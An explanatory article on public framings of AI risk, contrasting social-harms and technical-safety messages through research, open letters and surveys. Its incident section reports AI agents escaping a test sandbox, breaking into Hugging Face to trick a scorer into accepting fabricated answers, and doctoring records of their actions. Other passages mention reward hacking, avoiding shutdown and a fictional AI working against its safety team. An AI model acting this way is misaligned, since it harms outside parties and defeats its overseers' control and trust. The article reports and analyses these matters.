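# Framing AI risks for the public: social harms and technical safety

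## What are the social-harms and technical-safety framings of AI risk?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software, screen job applicants, give medical advice and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. People who warn the public about AI use two main framings. The social-harms framing is that companies and governments use AI in ways that discriminate, put people out of work, hurt children or concentrate power in a few firms. The technical-safety framing is that engineers cannot reliably control the most capable systems or prevent their misuse, and that the result could be a catastrophe. Its strongest form, the extinction message, is that AI could kill everyone.

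### What a frame is

Researchers who study AI messages mostly use the communication scholar Robert Entman's definition of a frame. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) defined framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them stand out in a text, to promote a particular view of a problem, its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. His example was American news coverage of the cold war. Reporters presented civil wars abroad as the problem and communist rebels as the cause, condemned atheistic aggression, and endorsed American support for the other side as the remedy. A text need not contain all four parts. What it leaves out can matter as much as what it includes, because few readers will think of a missing cause or remedy themselves.

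"Framing" refers to two rather different things. Equivalence framing describes the same fact in different words. In an experiment that Entman retells, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the safer programme was described as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it. When it was described as letting 400 die, which is the same outcome, 22 percent did. Emphasis framing changes which facts and values the audience hears about. For example, a majority of Americans supported the rights of people with AIDS when a survey question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health.

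The two framings of AI risk are emphasis framings, which means they present different claims rather than the same claim in different words. "AI will take people's jobs" could be true while "AI could escape human control" is false, or the reverse. *The End of Framing as we Know it* (Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar, 2016) criticizes Entman's definition of framing as too loose, because under it almost any difference between two texts counts as a difference in framing. If an experiment finds that a text about lost jobs persuades readers more than a text about runaway machines, the cause may simply be that the jobs text makes the better argument.

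### The vocabulary of AI risk

Algorithmic bias means that a computer system gives systematically worse results for some groups of people than for others. The bias usually comes from the training data. A program trained on a firm's past hiring decisions will tend to copy any prejudice that shaped them and apply it to every applicant.

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people want it to pursue. Developers train modern systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line. They often do this by rewarding results they can measure, and a system can learn to collect the reward without doing what its developers intended. The term also doesn't specify whom the system should be aligned with. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, note that people's stated goals, actual choices and interests can all conflict. They add that "misalignment"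 sounds like a euphemism for a biased decision about someone's credit score or criminal record.

Misuse does not require misalignment, because a user can ask for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon and the system can do exactly what they ask.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts wrote to advise policymakers, uses the term only when there is no clear path to regaining control. According to the report, the AI systems that existed in early 2026 could not yet cause this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that people could also lose control by deliberately releasing highly independent systems, or by letting AI gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence.

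An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls a risk catastrophic rather than existential if it threatens huge numbers of people but leaves survivors able to recover. People who worry about existential risk insist on prevention because humanity would have no chance to learn from the first failure.

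The meaning of "safety" is disputed. Leading AI developers mostly use the word in their safety frameworks to refer to misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. *Whose Safety?* (2026) adopts this meaning but notes that it is narrow. Bristow and colleagues object to reserving the word for extinction, because biased policing is also a safety issue for the people police stop.

### The two framings part by part

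The framings correspond loosely to two research fields, AI ethics and AI safety. But a framing is a way of presenting an issue, and researchers in one field can use the other's framing. An AI safety researcher, for example, can give a speech about lost jobs. The table below summarizes the typical message of each framing. It draws on Bristow and colleagues, who describe the stereotypes of the two camps to challenge them, and on *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), which compares 3,555 research papers.

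| | Social-harms framing | Technical-safety framing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical harms | Discrimination, unfair automated decisions, surveillance, lost jobs, damage to children, environmental costs | Large cyberattacks, AI-aided weapons, loss of control, extinction |
| Victims | Particular people: minorities, workers, children, the poor | Everyone, often including future generations |
| Culprits | Companies and public bodies that build, sell and use AI | Unsolved engineering problems, malicious users, a race between companies and between countries |
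| Time scale | Now, and for as long as the practice lasts | Mostly the coming years, with early signs today |
| Evidence | Documented cases, audits, testimony | Laboratory tests, incidents, forecasts, theoretical argument |
| Remedies | Liability, audits, rights of appeal, a say for the people affected | Alignment and monitoring research, tests for dangerous abilities, limits on development, treaties |

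Most of the disagreement comes from differing views of the culprits. The social-harms framing attributes the harm to social causes, namely prejudice and inequality that existed before the software and are amplified by it, and to identifiable people who chose to deploy it. The technical-safety framing attributes it to a technical problem. Nobody knows how to specify what humans want precisely enough for a very capable machine, so a well-meaning company could fail as badly as a careless one. Bristow and colleagues note that social problems are usually harder to fix than technical ones, yet the people who call the problem social have more faith that developers could do something about it. Those who call it technical tend to see developers as caught in a competition that no single firm can leave.

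The moral judgements differ too. Bristow and colleagues find mainly utilitarian values in work on alignment, where the aim is to improve the total welfare of everyone, including future generations. In work on AI ethics they find egalitarian or prioritarian values, which give extra weight to people who are already badly off. Two people with the same estimates of how likely each outcome is could therefore disagree about which risk to warn the public of first.

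Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that words such as "injustice", "disparity" and "recourse" appear almost entirely in the ethics papers, which deal largely with tangible harms. The safety papers mostly concern harms expected from future AI capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges the same weakness, since the evidence for risks from future capabilities comes from modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory. Both fields, however, study malicious use and criticise governance as inadequate, although ethics researchers mostly want governance to assign liability and safety researchers mostly want it to secure technical reliability.

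### One incident, told twice

In July 2026 people who use the technical-safety framing gained a real event to cite, which researchers have since presented to focus groups. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could hack. In a statement published on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had given its model GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype a set of hacking problems in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. To measure their full ability, it had reduced the safeguards that normally make its models refuse such work. The models found a way onto the internet, inferred that the answers might be at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into its systems. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reported that Hugging Face learned only days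 later who was responsible.

On 26 August, OpenAI and two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published fuller accounts that corrected the earlier explanation of the motive. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the agents (copies of the models working on their own) had already found a way to fabricate answers. They broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. About 700 agents took part.

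The social-harms framing of the incident focuses on OpenAI's conduct. While preparing to go public, the company built a product that can hack, reduced its safety limits and tested it in a poorly secured environment. Staff had seen agents go online without permission a month or more before. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the employees on call let the test continue. OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for this kind of shortcut. Another company bore the damage, and OpenAI took about a week to find out. Most of these details come from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls it "a story about OpenAI's lack of responsibility". In this framing, the remedy is accountability through basic engineering standards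 and officials who can punish firms for ignoring them. Alabama's attorney general has sent OpenAI a subpoena.

The episode can also be framed as a technical-safety problem. A leading company gave its strongest models a narrow task. Nobody told them to attack a real business, but they got out of a closed environment, chose a target, worked together by the hundreds and altered the records of their own actions. The company did not notice for a week, and the next models will be more capable. Nate Soares, who directs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, called the episode "a warning shot to not make them smarter" in the Inquirer's *AI models’ breakout from human control sparks ‘told-you-so’ moment*. In response, he proposed global cooperation, starting with talks between the United States and China.

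Both versions consist of true statements. Speakers who blame corporate negligence say little about the agents' choice of target and efforts at concealment, which no engineer had ordered. Those who describe runaway machines leave out the reduced safeguards, the alarm in June and the fairly modest damage (some login details, internal data and four private collections of code). Both groups mention the week of ignorance, either as proof of carelessness or as proof that control is hard. The legal-affairs site Lawfare observed that OpenAI's own first statement described no negligence, only models so capable that they broke out.

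The experts who spoke to reporters in July were divided in the same way, and the August findings count against the unqualified version of each position. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told NPR that the system had followed specific instructions and had not gone rogue. OpenAI has not published the exact instructions, so outsiders cannot fully check this, but the system's doctoring of its own records fits poorly with his account. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University said that the agent "did this hack all by itself", which leaves out the training that had rewarded similar behaviour. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, took a middle position that has held up better. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, he accepted the word "rogue" for behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, without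 attributing malicious goals to the model.

The two remedies are also compatible. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, asked in a single post for mandatory independent testing, compulsory disclosure of incidents and international cooperation. However, this example makes the overlap look larger than it is, because it doesn't involve much of what people mean by social harm. *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026) describes left-wing campaigners concerned about data centres, surveillance and the working conditions of data workers in poor countries. Many of them regard talk of runaway AI as a distraction.

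### Two distinctions, not one

Journalists often call the two framings "present harms" and "future risks", a shorthand that has never been very accurate. The Hugging Face break-in in July, for example, was a technical failure of control. Bristow and colleagues point out that bias and inequality will persist for the foreseeable future, while failures of control may do serious damage within a decade. They also find the terms "near-term" and "long-term" loaded, since the first can suggest short-sightedness and the second a flattering kind of foresight. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, wants to drop the terms altogether, because many experts' estimates of when AI will rival humans have shrunk from decades to single-digit years.

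The social and technical framings differ over where harm comes from and who could fix it, which is a separate question from whether the harm is present or future. Survey answers about existential and immediate risks form separate factors, but the causes of those risks do not divide as neatly by date.

Prisons already use AI to monitor inmates' phone calls, a present harm with social roots. If this surveillance were extended to a whole country, the result could be a government that nobody can ever remove, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* counts among the existential risks. This could happen without any AI system disobeying its operators. Better alignment might make it worse, since such a government would want perfectly obedient systems.

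Mass unemployment from AI is mostly a future risk, and its causes are largely social. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists it among the dangers that could destabilise entire economies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also has a section on jobs, although its title refers only to safety. It reports no effect on overall employment, some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations such as writing, and disagreement among economists about what comes next. A campaigner can present the same forecast as a problem of employers cutting wages or of machines outperforming people at most work. The first framing leads to remedies in labour law and redistribution, and the second to limits on how capable the machines may become.

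Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, are even harder to classify because the same weapon could raise both social-harms and technical-safety concerns. Its software might mistake members of one ethnic group for combatants more often than members of other groups, which is algorithmic bias with lethal results that an army and its supplier chose to accept. Two such weapons might also escalate a clash faster than officers can intervene, which is a loss of control, at least temporarily.

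Control could also be lost slowly, as the Singapore document describes. Companies and ministries might hand decisions to AI systems one at a time, each for a sensible reason, until taking the decisions back would bring the economy to a halt. Safety researchers class this as loss of control, but its causes would be competition, cost-cutting and concentrated ownership, which critics of social harms have long complained about.

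## How did researchers come to be divided, and how deep is the division?

Two groups of researchers came to the dangers of AI by separate routes, although one field could have studied biased weapons, permanent surveillance and a slow transfer of power to machines together. By 2023, some of them were attacking each other in public. Their quarrel is harsher than one would expect from the differences between their research papers.

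### Two origins

AI safety began largely as philosophy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher and writer, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, asked what would happen if people built a machine far more intelligent than themselves. Yudkowsky came to believe that such a machine, built with current methods, would be uncontrollable and kill everyone. Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, argued that the outcome could be so good or so bad that work on alignment had to come first. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) describe how a later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned these worries into five engineering problems, including reward hacking (collecting a reward without doing the intended job) and supervising a system whose work people cannot easily check. The field took much of its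 moral outlook from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often prioritize preventing extinction.

AI ethics began with faults in software that people already used. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that Google searches for first names common among Black people were 25% more likely to bring up advertisements for criminal-record searches. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported on software that American judges used to estimate the risk of reoffending. The software wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely to reoffend almost twice as often as it did white defendants. Researchers who studied such cases met at a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency, and since 2018 the field has had its own conferences, FAccT and AIES.

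Crawford, who studies AI's social effects, and Calo, a law professor, cited both findings in *Nature* in 2016 when they complained of "a major blind spot in thinking about AI". They had helped to organise four White House workshops on AI. They wrote that hospitals and courts were already using AI, but that there was no agreed method for assessing its lasting effects on people. Public debate, they said, was mostly about thought experiments, above all the possibility that a superintelligent machine would rule or destroy humanity. Their complaint was an early version of the distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms.

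Crawford and Calo wanted researchers to study each AI system together with the institutions around it. One of their examples was a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It recommended sending patients with asthma home, although asthma put them at high risk. The hospital had always sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records of people who needed further care. A safety researcher could use the same example, because the program had learned a pattern in its data that the doctors did not want it to learn.

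### The dispute at Google

In late 2020 the ethics researchers' main opponent was a company, Google. Timnit Gebru, a leader of Google's Ethical AI group, had written the paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with the linguist Emily Bender and others. The title compares a language model to a parrot because the model strings words together by probability without understanding them. Fortune (2020) reported that the paper highlighted racial bias in such models, that Google was using one in its search engine, and that Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper.

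Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff the paper ignored too much relevant research. According to MIT Technology Review (2020), he also said that Gebru had threatened to resign unless Google met certain conditions, but Gebru said she had asked to negotiate. Google announced it had accepted her resignation. Margaret Mitchell, another leader of the group and a co-author of the paper, also lost her job. Language Log's *Stochastic parrots* describes both women as "fired (or declared to have resigned)". The paper appeared at FAccT in 2021.

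AI safety researchers were not involved in this dispute, but it helps explain the bitterness that followed. Bristow and colleagues note that the companies that had penalised some ethics researchers for raising concerns were often ones that now invest in alignment, or at least claim to support it. When executives of such companies began to warn of extinction, people who had lost their jobs for raising concerns about present harms had reason to be suspicious.

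### The open letters of 2023

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter. It called on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reproduced part of the text, in which the signatories asked whether people should automate away all jobs and build "nonhuman minds" that might replace humans. They wrote that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions.

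The letter cited the *Stochastic Parrots* paper in support. Three days later, the paper's four co-authors replied. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as marking synthetic images and text so that people can recognise them, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. They blamed longtermism, the view that people who may live in the far future matter as much as people alive today, and said that it ignored actual harms. They wrote that the letter addressed none of the continuing harms, which they listed as the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power.

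They also objected to the letter's phrase "powerful digital minds", arguing that it treats software as an agent and so takes responsibility away from the companies that build it. They wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products generate. They agreed that technology executives should not decide alone, but did not trust academics who depend on industry money either. They said that migrants facing automated border controls, workers traumatised by filtering AI outputs and artists whose work companies had taken should have a say.

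The charge that the letter addressed no present harm was too strong. Gebru and colleagues had just praised its proposal for marking synthetic media, which were on their own list of harms. Their complaint about the letter's emphasis was fairer. Mitchell told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* also reported her more practical objection that nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT4".

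In May, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and more than 350 others signed the one-sentence statement on extinction that Goudarzi (2023) reported. *Nature* responded in June with an editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors described warnings of extinction as fearmongering and said that the image of an all-powerful machine helped technology firms attract investment and resist regulation.

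The philosopher Huw Price answered them in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He recalled the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather would damage its seals. Ignoring a real danger of extinction would do far more harm than investigating a false one, so Price put the burden of proof on people who want to set the danger aside. He doubted that the editors of *Nature* had the expertise to meet it.

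One objection is that this principle would forbid almost anything, since someone can always imagine a disaster. Price replied that the probabilities experts give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. This reply relies on forecasts that the critics reject. His argument still works against the demand to stop talking about extinction, because to justify that demand the editors would have to be extremely confident that the forecasters were wrong. It does not show that extinction deserves more attention than bias, and Price did not claim that it does. He wanted a single community to deal with both.

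By this time journalists were writing of a "schism". In a July 2023 post excerpted by OODA Loop, Bender called the word ahistorical, because a schism divides something that was once whole and these two groups never were. The two fields' separate origins support her view. But an outsider could easily assume otherwise. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on safety, admitted that until recently he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant roughly the same thing. He then found, as Häggström recounts, that the two communities "despise each other".

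### The charges and the replies

Researchers on the ethics side accuse the safety side of speculation and sloppy science. Bristow and colleagues collected these complaints, including that people who warn of extinction do not describe how it would happen, give it probabilities without evidence and misleadingly compare AI to nuclear weapons. Häggström replies that detailed arguments exist and that the critics rarely answer them. Price responds to the complaint about probabilities by pointing out that the Challenger engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that people who manage risks often have to use rough expert judgements. He concedes that the Challenger comparison is imperfect, because those engineers had designed the parts whose failure they predicted, while nobody has yet built the machines that safety researchers fear most.

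The critics also distrust the people who give and fund the warnings. They say AI safety consists mainly of highly educated white men from wealthy backgrounds, who worry about extinction because other harms of AI are unlikely to reach them. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that the Musk Foundation gave the Future of Life Institute about $4.2 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor. The source of funding is a good reason to check a warning, but doesn't make it false. Some critics trace the whole field to eugenics, through seven movements that they group under the acronym TESCREAL. Defenders reply that the acronym merges quite different ideas, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe.

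People on the safety side say that their critics neglect much larger stakes. Some argue that dealing only with biased algorithms would be like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, considers the replacement of humans by smarter machines a more serious threat than discrimination, although he adds that people must urgently confront discrimination too. Safety researchers also complain that critics use insults instead of arguments, such as calling language models "spicy autocorrect".

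According to Bristow and colleagues, most ethics researchers consider uncontrollable AI impossible or extremely unlikely in the foreseeable future. This may be the root of the whole disagreement. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 makes it harder to argue that uncontrollable AI is impossible, though the incident was far from an extinction-level event.

Both groups distrust what companies do for their image. Some people on the safety side dismiss work on offensive or biased outputs as public relations for AI companies. Crawford and Calo had made a similar complaint from the social-harms side. They cited Google, which adjusted its image-recognition software after it labelled a Black couple as gorillas, as an example of firms taking basic steps to avoid scrutiny.

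Häggström found that nearly all the calls for the other side to be quiet came from AI ethics, and that the safety researchers he spoke to hardly ever objected to the ethicists' actual work. He had expected both sides to be equally hostile, and he admits that his own sympathies lie with AI safety. Bristow and colleagues record contempt on both sides, including safety researchers who dismissed ethics concerns as "pet issues" or a fight over status.

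### Who works with whom

Open letters show what the most vocal researchers think. Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the division more broadly by examining who writes papers together. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing in general, and the other three specialise in ethics or trustworthy AI.

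Roytburg and Miller first kept every paper that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. In a trial on 225 papers, the keywords caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but also let through many irrelevant ones. They therefore used a language model to screen the remaining titles and abstracts and discard papers that were mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. The number of papers per year rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024, according to the published version of their study.

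About 45% of papers matched only safety keywords and counted as "pure" safety, 46% matched only ethics keywords and counted as "pure" ethics, and the rest, fewer than 10%, counted as mixed. The keywords are only a rough guide to a paper's field. "Explainability" is on the safety list and "AI regulation" is on the ethics list, so a study of how to explain loan refusals could count as safety, and a plan to regulate catastrophic risks could count as ethics.

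Roytburg and Miller labeled authors in the same way, based on all their papers. They then drew a network of the 4,564 people with at least two papers and linked those who had written a paper together. They found that 83.1% of the links were between people in the same group, a tendency that network researchers call homophily.

We can learn little from the 83% figure about authors who work on both subjects. Of the links that involve safety authors, 73.5% are with other safety authors, and the equivalent for ethics authors is 68.2%. These percentages fit together if, for every 100 links between safety authors, there are about 77 between ethics authors and 36 across the divide, since 177 out of 213 is 83%. Those totals include no links to mixed authors, who make up 51% of the people in the network, so Roytburg and Miller must have either left them out or assigned each of them to a side.

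The separation is still considerable. If people had chosen their co-authors without regard to group, only about 51% of these links would have been within a group. But the method produces some of the separation, because authors get their labels from their papers. Two people who always write together will always have the same label.

Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors from safety researchers to ethics researchers to see who connects the groups. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of these chains. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields is fragile because it depends on a few brokers, who might write one paper with safety specialists and another with ethics specialists. But their own check weakens this conclusion, because the best-connected 1% still lay on 52.9% of the chains when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random.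 Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having many co-authors, and has little to do with ethics or safety.

An ethics researcher is slightly closer to the average safety researcher than to the average colleague in ethics, which does not quite fit the word "schism" either. A chain of at most five links connects 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, but only 15.0% of pairs within ethics. The figure is 23.6% for pairs within safety, and 21.5% for safety–ethics pairs when the labels are random. AI ethics seems to be a loose collection of small groups.

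Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that co-authorship also cannot show who reads whom. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the titles and abstracts of papers from the two fields have become more alike over time, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to the typical ethics paper. The fields could be converging, or the change could partly reflect AI writing tools that make all abstracts sound the same. Both fields now study misleading benchmarks and ways for AI systems to learn human values, but their methods still differ. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects, which safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers monitor the written reasoning of AI models for signs of trouble, a practice Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not find in the ethics papers.

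### Do sceptics simply not know the arguments?

A different explanation for the division is ignorance of AI safety. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Their answers fell into two clusters, with some seeing AI as a controllable tool and others expecting future AI to be an agent that people might not be able to control. Those who saw AI as a tool tended to know less about AI safety.

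Instrumental convergence is the idea that an AI system with almost any goal will tend to seek the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. Most respondents (63%) had never heard of the term or knew only the name. Those who knew it better tended to agree less that others overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers). There was a bigger gap on another question. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others.

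Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. But the causation could equally run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Belonging to a community could also explain both the knowledge and the worry. About a tenth of the sample of 111 were safety researchers, mostly recruited through a fellowship programme that also funded the study. They would know their field's vocabulary and share its concerns, and even a group that small can create a weak correlation.

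To test whether information changes minds, Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short passages, three of which warned about advanced technology. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance. This is weak evidence against the ignorance theory, because only 87 people reached this part of the survey and a short passage teaches less than studying a subject. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed responded. Field also asked nothing about concepts from AI ethics, so the survey cannot show whether safety researchers are just as ignorant of that subject.

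Even the sceptics in the sample were not hostile to safety work. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. One respondent, who would be hard to place in either camp, said the biggest misconception was that catastrophe would come from rogue AI, when it could come from slow structural harms such as growing inequality.

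### More than two camps

Bristow and colleagues think that such people are common and call the division a "false binary". Experts also disagree about whether current methods will lead to machines that can do most jobs, whether companies should release their models for anyone to modify, and whether there is a global race to build AI. A person's answer to one of these questions does not determine their answers to the others. Other groups include accelerationists, who want faster AI development, and security specialists. Both the political left and the political right include people who take uncontrollable AI seriously and people who dismiss it.

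The network study gives this view some support, since half of its repeat authors had used the vocabulary of both fields. Its method could not have detected a third camp, because it placed everyone on a single line from ethics to safety. Bristow and colleagues did not measure how common mixed views are either. They argue from published writing and social media, and they withheld some references to protect the people involved.

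They worry that researchers will start to behave as the stereotypes predict. Scholars of conflict have found that disputes tend to get worse when knowing someone's view on one question is enough to guess the rest. People who sometimes agree with the other side make this less likely. Bristow and colleagues believe that most researchers would cooperate on reasonable terms. Some on the ethics side first want safety researchers to admit that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies, whether or not the risk is real.

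## How do people who warn of catastrophe make their case?

People who warn of an AI catastrophe fear an event that has never happened, so they can't point to victims as critics of biased software can. They rely mostly on expert authority, forecasts, stories and experiments instead. Their demands have grown. In their best-known warning, in 2023, they asked only that the world take the risk of extinction seriously. By 2025 many of them wanted governments to ban the technology they feared.

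### One sentence, hundreds of experts

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published that warning on 30 May 2023. The signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ...". Besides Altman and Hassabis, they included Bill Gates, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

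CAIS explained that experts found it hard to voice such fears and that it wanted to show them how many others felt the same. The comparison helped because governments already sign treaties about nuclear weapons and pay for defences against pandemics. A reader who accepts it will tend to think of AI as a matter for governments rather than science fiction.

In Entman's terms, the signatories named a problem and implied a moral judgement, but gave no cause or remedy. This allowed the heads of companies racing to build advanced AI to sign alongside people who wanted them to stop. It also left readers without an explanation of how AI would kill people, which they don't need for a virus or a warhead. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, told the New York Times that a long list of proposals would have diluted the message. Critics of the pause letter two months earlier had attacked its details, which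 supports his view.

### Putting a number on it

Some people who warn of catastrophe state how likely they think it is, a figure known as P(doom). Hinton has put the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. When the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI, the figure was 10%.

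The second number should be lower, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction. AI Impacts asked different random groups the two questions, so no respondent gave inconsistent answers. But if changing the wording can double the answer, the answers are very rough estimates.

The numbers also refer to different events. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the Interconnects newsletter, complains that people who discuss "existential risk" often mean very different things. He considers extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but takes seriously the chance of AI-aided cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and of biological disasters. People who defend P(doom) usually argue that anyone who calls the risk negligible is also making an estimate, and that others can at least challenge a number.

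### How small a chance is enough?

The exact number matters less if Huw Price is right that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms treat many people as possible heart attack patients even though they turn out to be fine, because missing a real heart attack could be fatal. Criminal courts accept the opposite error and let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse. With AI, wrongly dismissing the danger could kill eight billion people.

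Price suggests commercial aviation as a benchmark. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one for every ten million flights. He treats this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity, and the 5% in the survey is half a million times higher.

The objection to this reasoning is that it has no natural limit. Philosophers call the problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. However little the victim believes him, the stranger can keep raising the promised reward until its size multiplied by its probability exceeds the value of the wallet. A threatened harm can likewise be made large enough to outweigh its low probability. Bostrom has estimated that Earth could support at least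 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. If all of them count, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction is equivalent to ten million deaths and outweighs almost any problem people have today.

Price accepts that this is a reasonable worry, and says that in practice people must rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm. His main reply is that experts' probabilities for an AI disaster are not tiny. This is a judgement about AI rather than a general rule for where to stop. It is enough to justify studying the danger, which costs little. A ban on advanced AI would have far greater drawbacks, because it could delay new medicines, for example. Anyone who proposes a ban needs to argue that the risk is substantial, not just above zero.

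### A story with dates

Some warnings use a story to show what a catastrophe would look like, which a percentage can't do. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025, tells one such story almost month by month. A fictional company called OpenBrain uses its AI systems to speed up its own research, and each system helps to build a better one. China steals one of the models. In late 2027 OpenBrain's safety team finds evidence that the newest system is working against them, and a small committee must decide whether to slow down. Readers can choose between two endings. If the committee doesn't slow down, AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. If it does, humanity survives, but a handful of people control the most powerful AI systems.

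The co-authors wanted a forecast concrete enough for others to dispute, and they invited readers to write rival scenarios. The detail makes the story easy to imagine but less likely to come true. If a plot needs ten events in a row and each has an 80% chance, the whole plot has about an 11% chance. Yet psychologists have found that people often consider a detailed story more probable than a vague one. The obvious reply is that the warning does not depend on this exact plot, because many other paths could lead to the same end.

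The year in the title caused more trouble. Even at publication, some of the co-authors expected the decisive advances to come later than 2027, and by the end of 2025 Kokotajlo's own central estimate was around 2030. A physicist who blogs under the name titotal had also criticized the calculations. One equation predicted superhuman programming within a few years even when the user entered implausibly low abilities for present-day systems. The team accepted some of the criticisms and revised its model. A missed date is weak evidence about whether the danger is real, but opponents can easily use it to ridicule the warning. The group has kept the format anyway, and AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #77* reported on its next scenario, "AI 2040: Plan A", in the summer of 2026.

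### A book without hedges

Yudkowsky and Soares are certain of catastrophe if superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) is built with anything like current methods, but they don't predict a date. The title of their bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, nearly sums up the claim, apart from those limits on the kind of AI and how it is built.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives developers no precise control over the goals a system acquires. They compare training to human evolution, which favoured a taste for energy-rich food in people who later invented sweeteners with no calories. They say a superintelligence with slightly wrong goals would take the resources that humans need, and humans could no more stop it than a beginner could beat the best chess program. The program's victory is predictable even though its moves are not.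 They want a treaty that would stop anyone from running more than a few advanced chips without monitoring, and they want governments to be willing to destroy a data centre that defies it.

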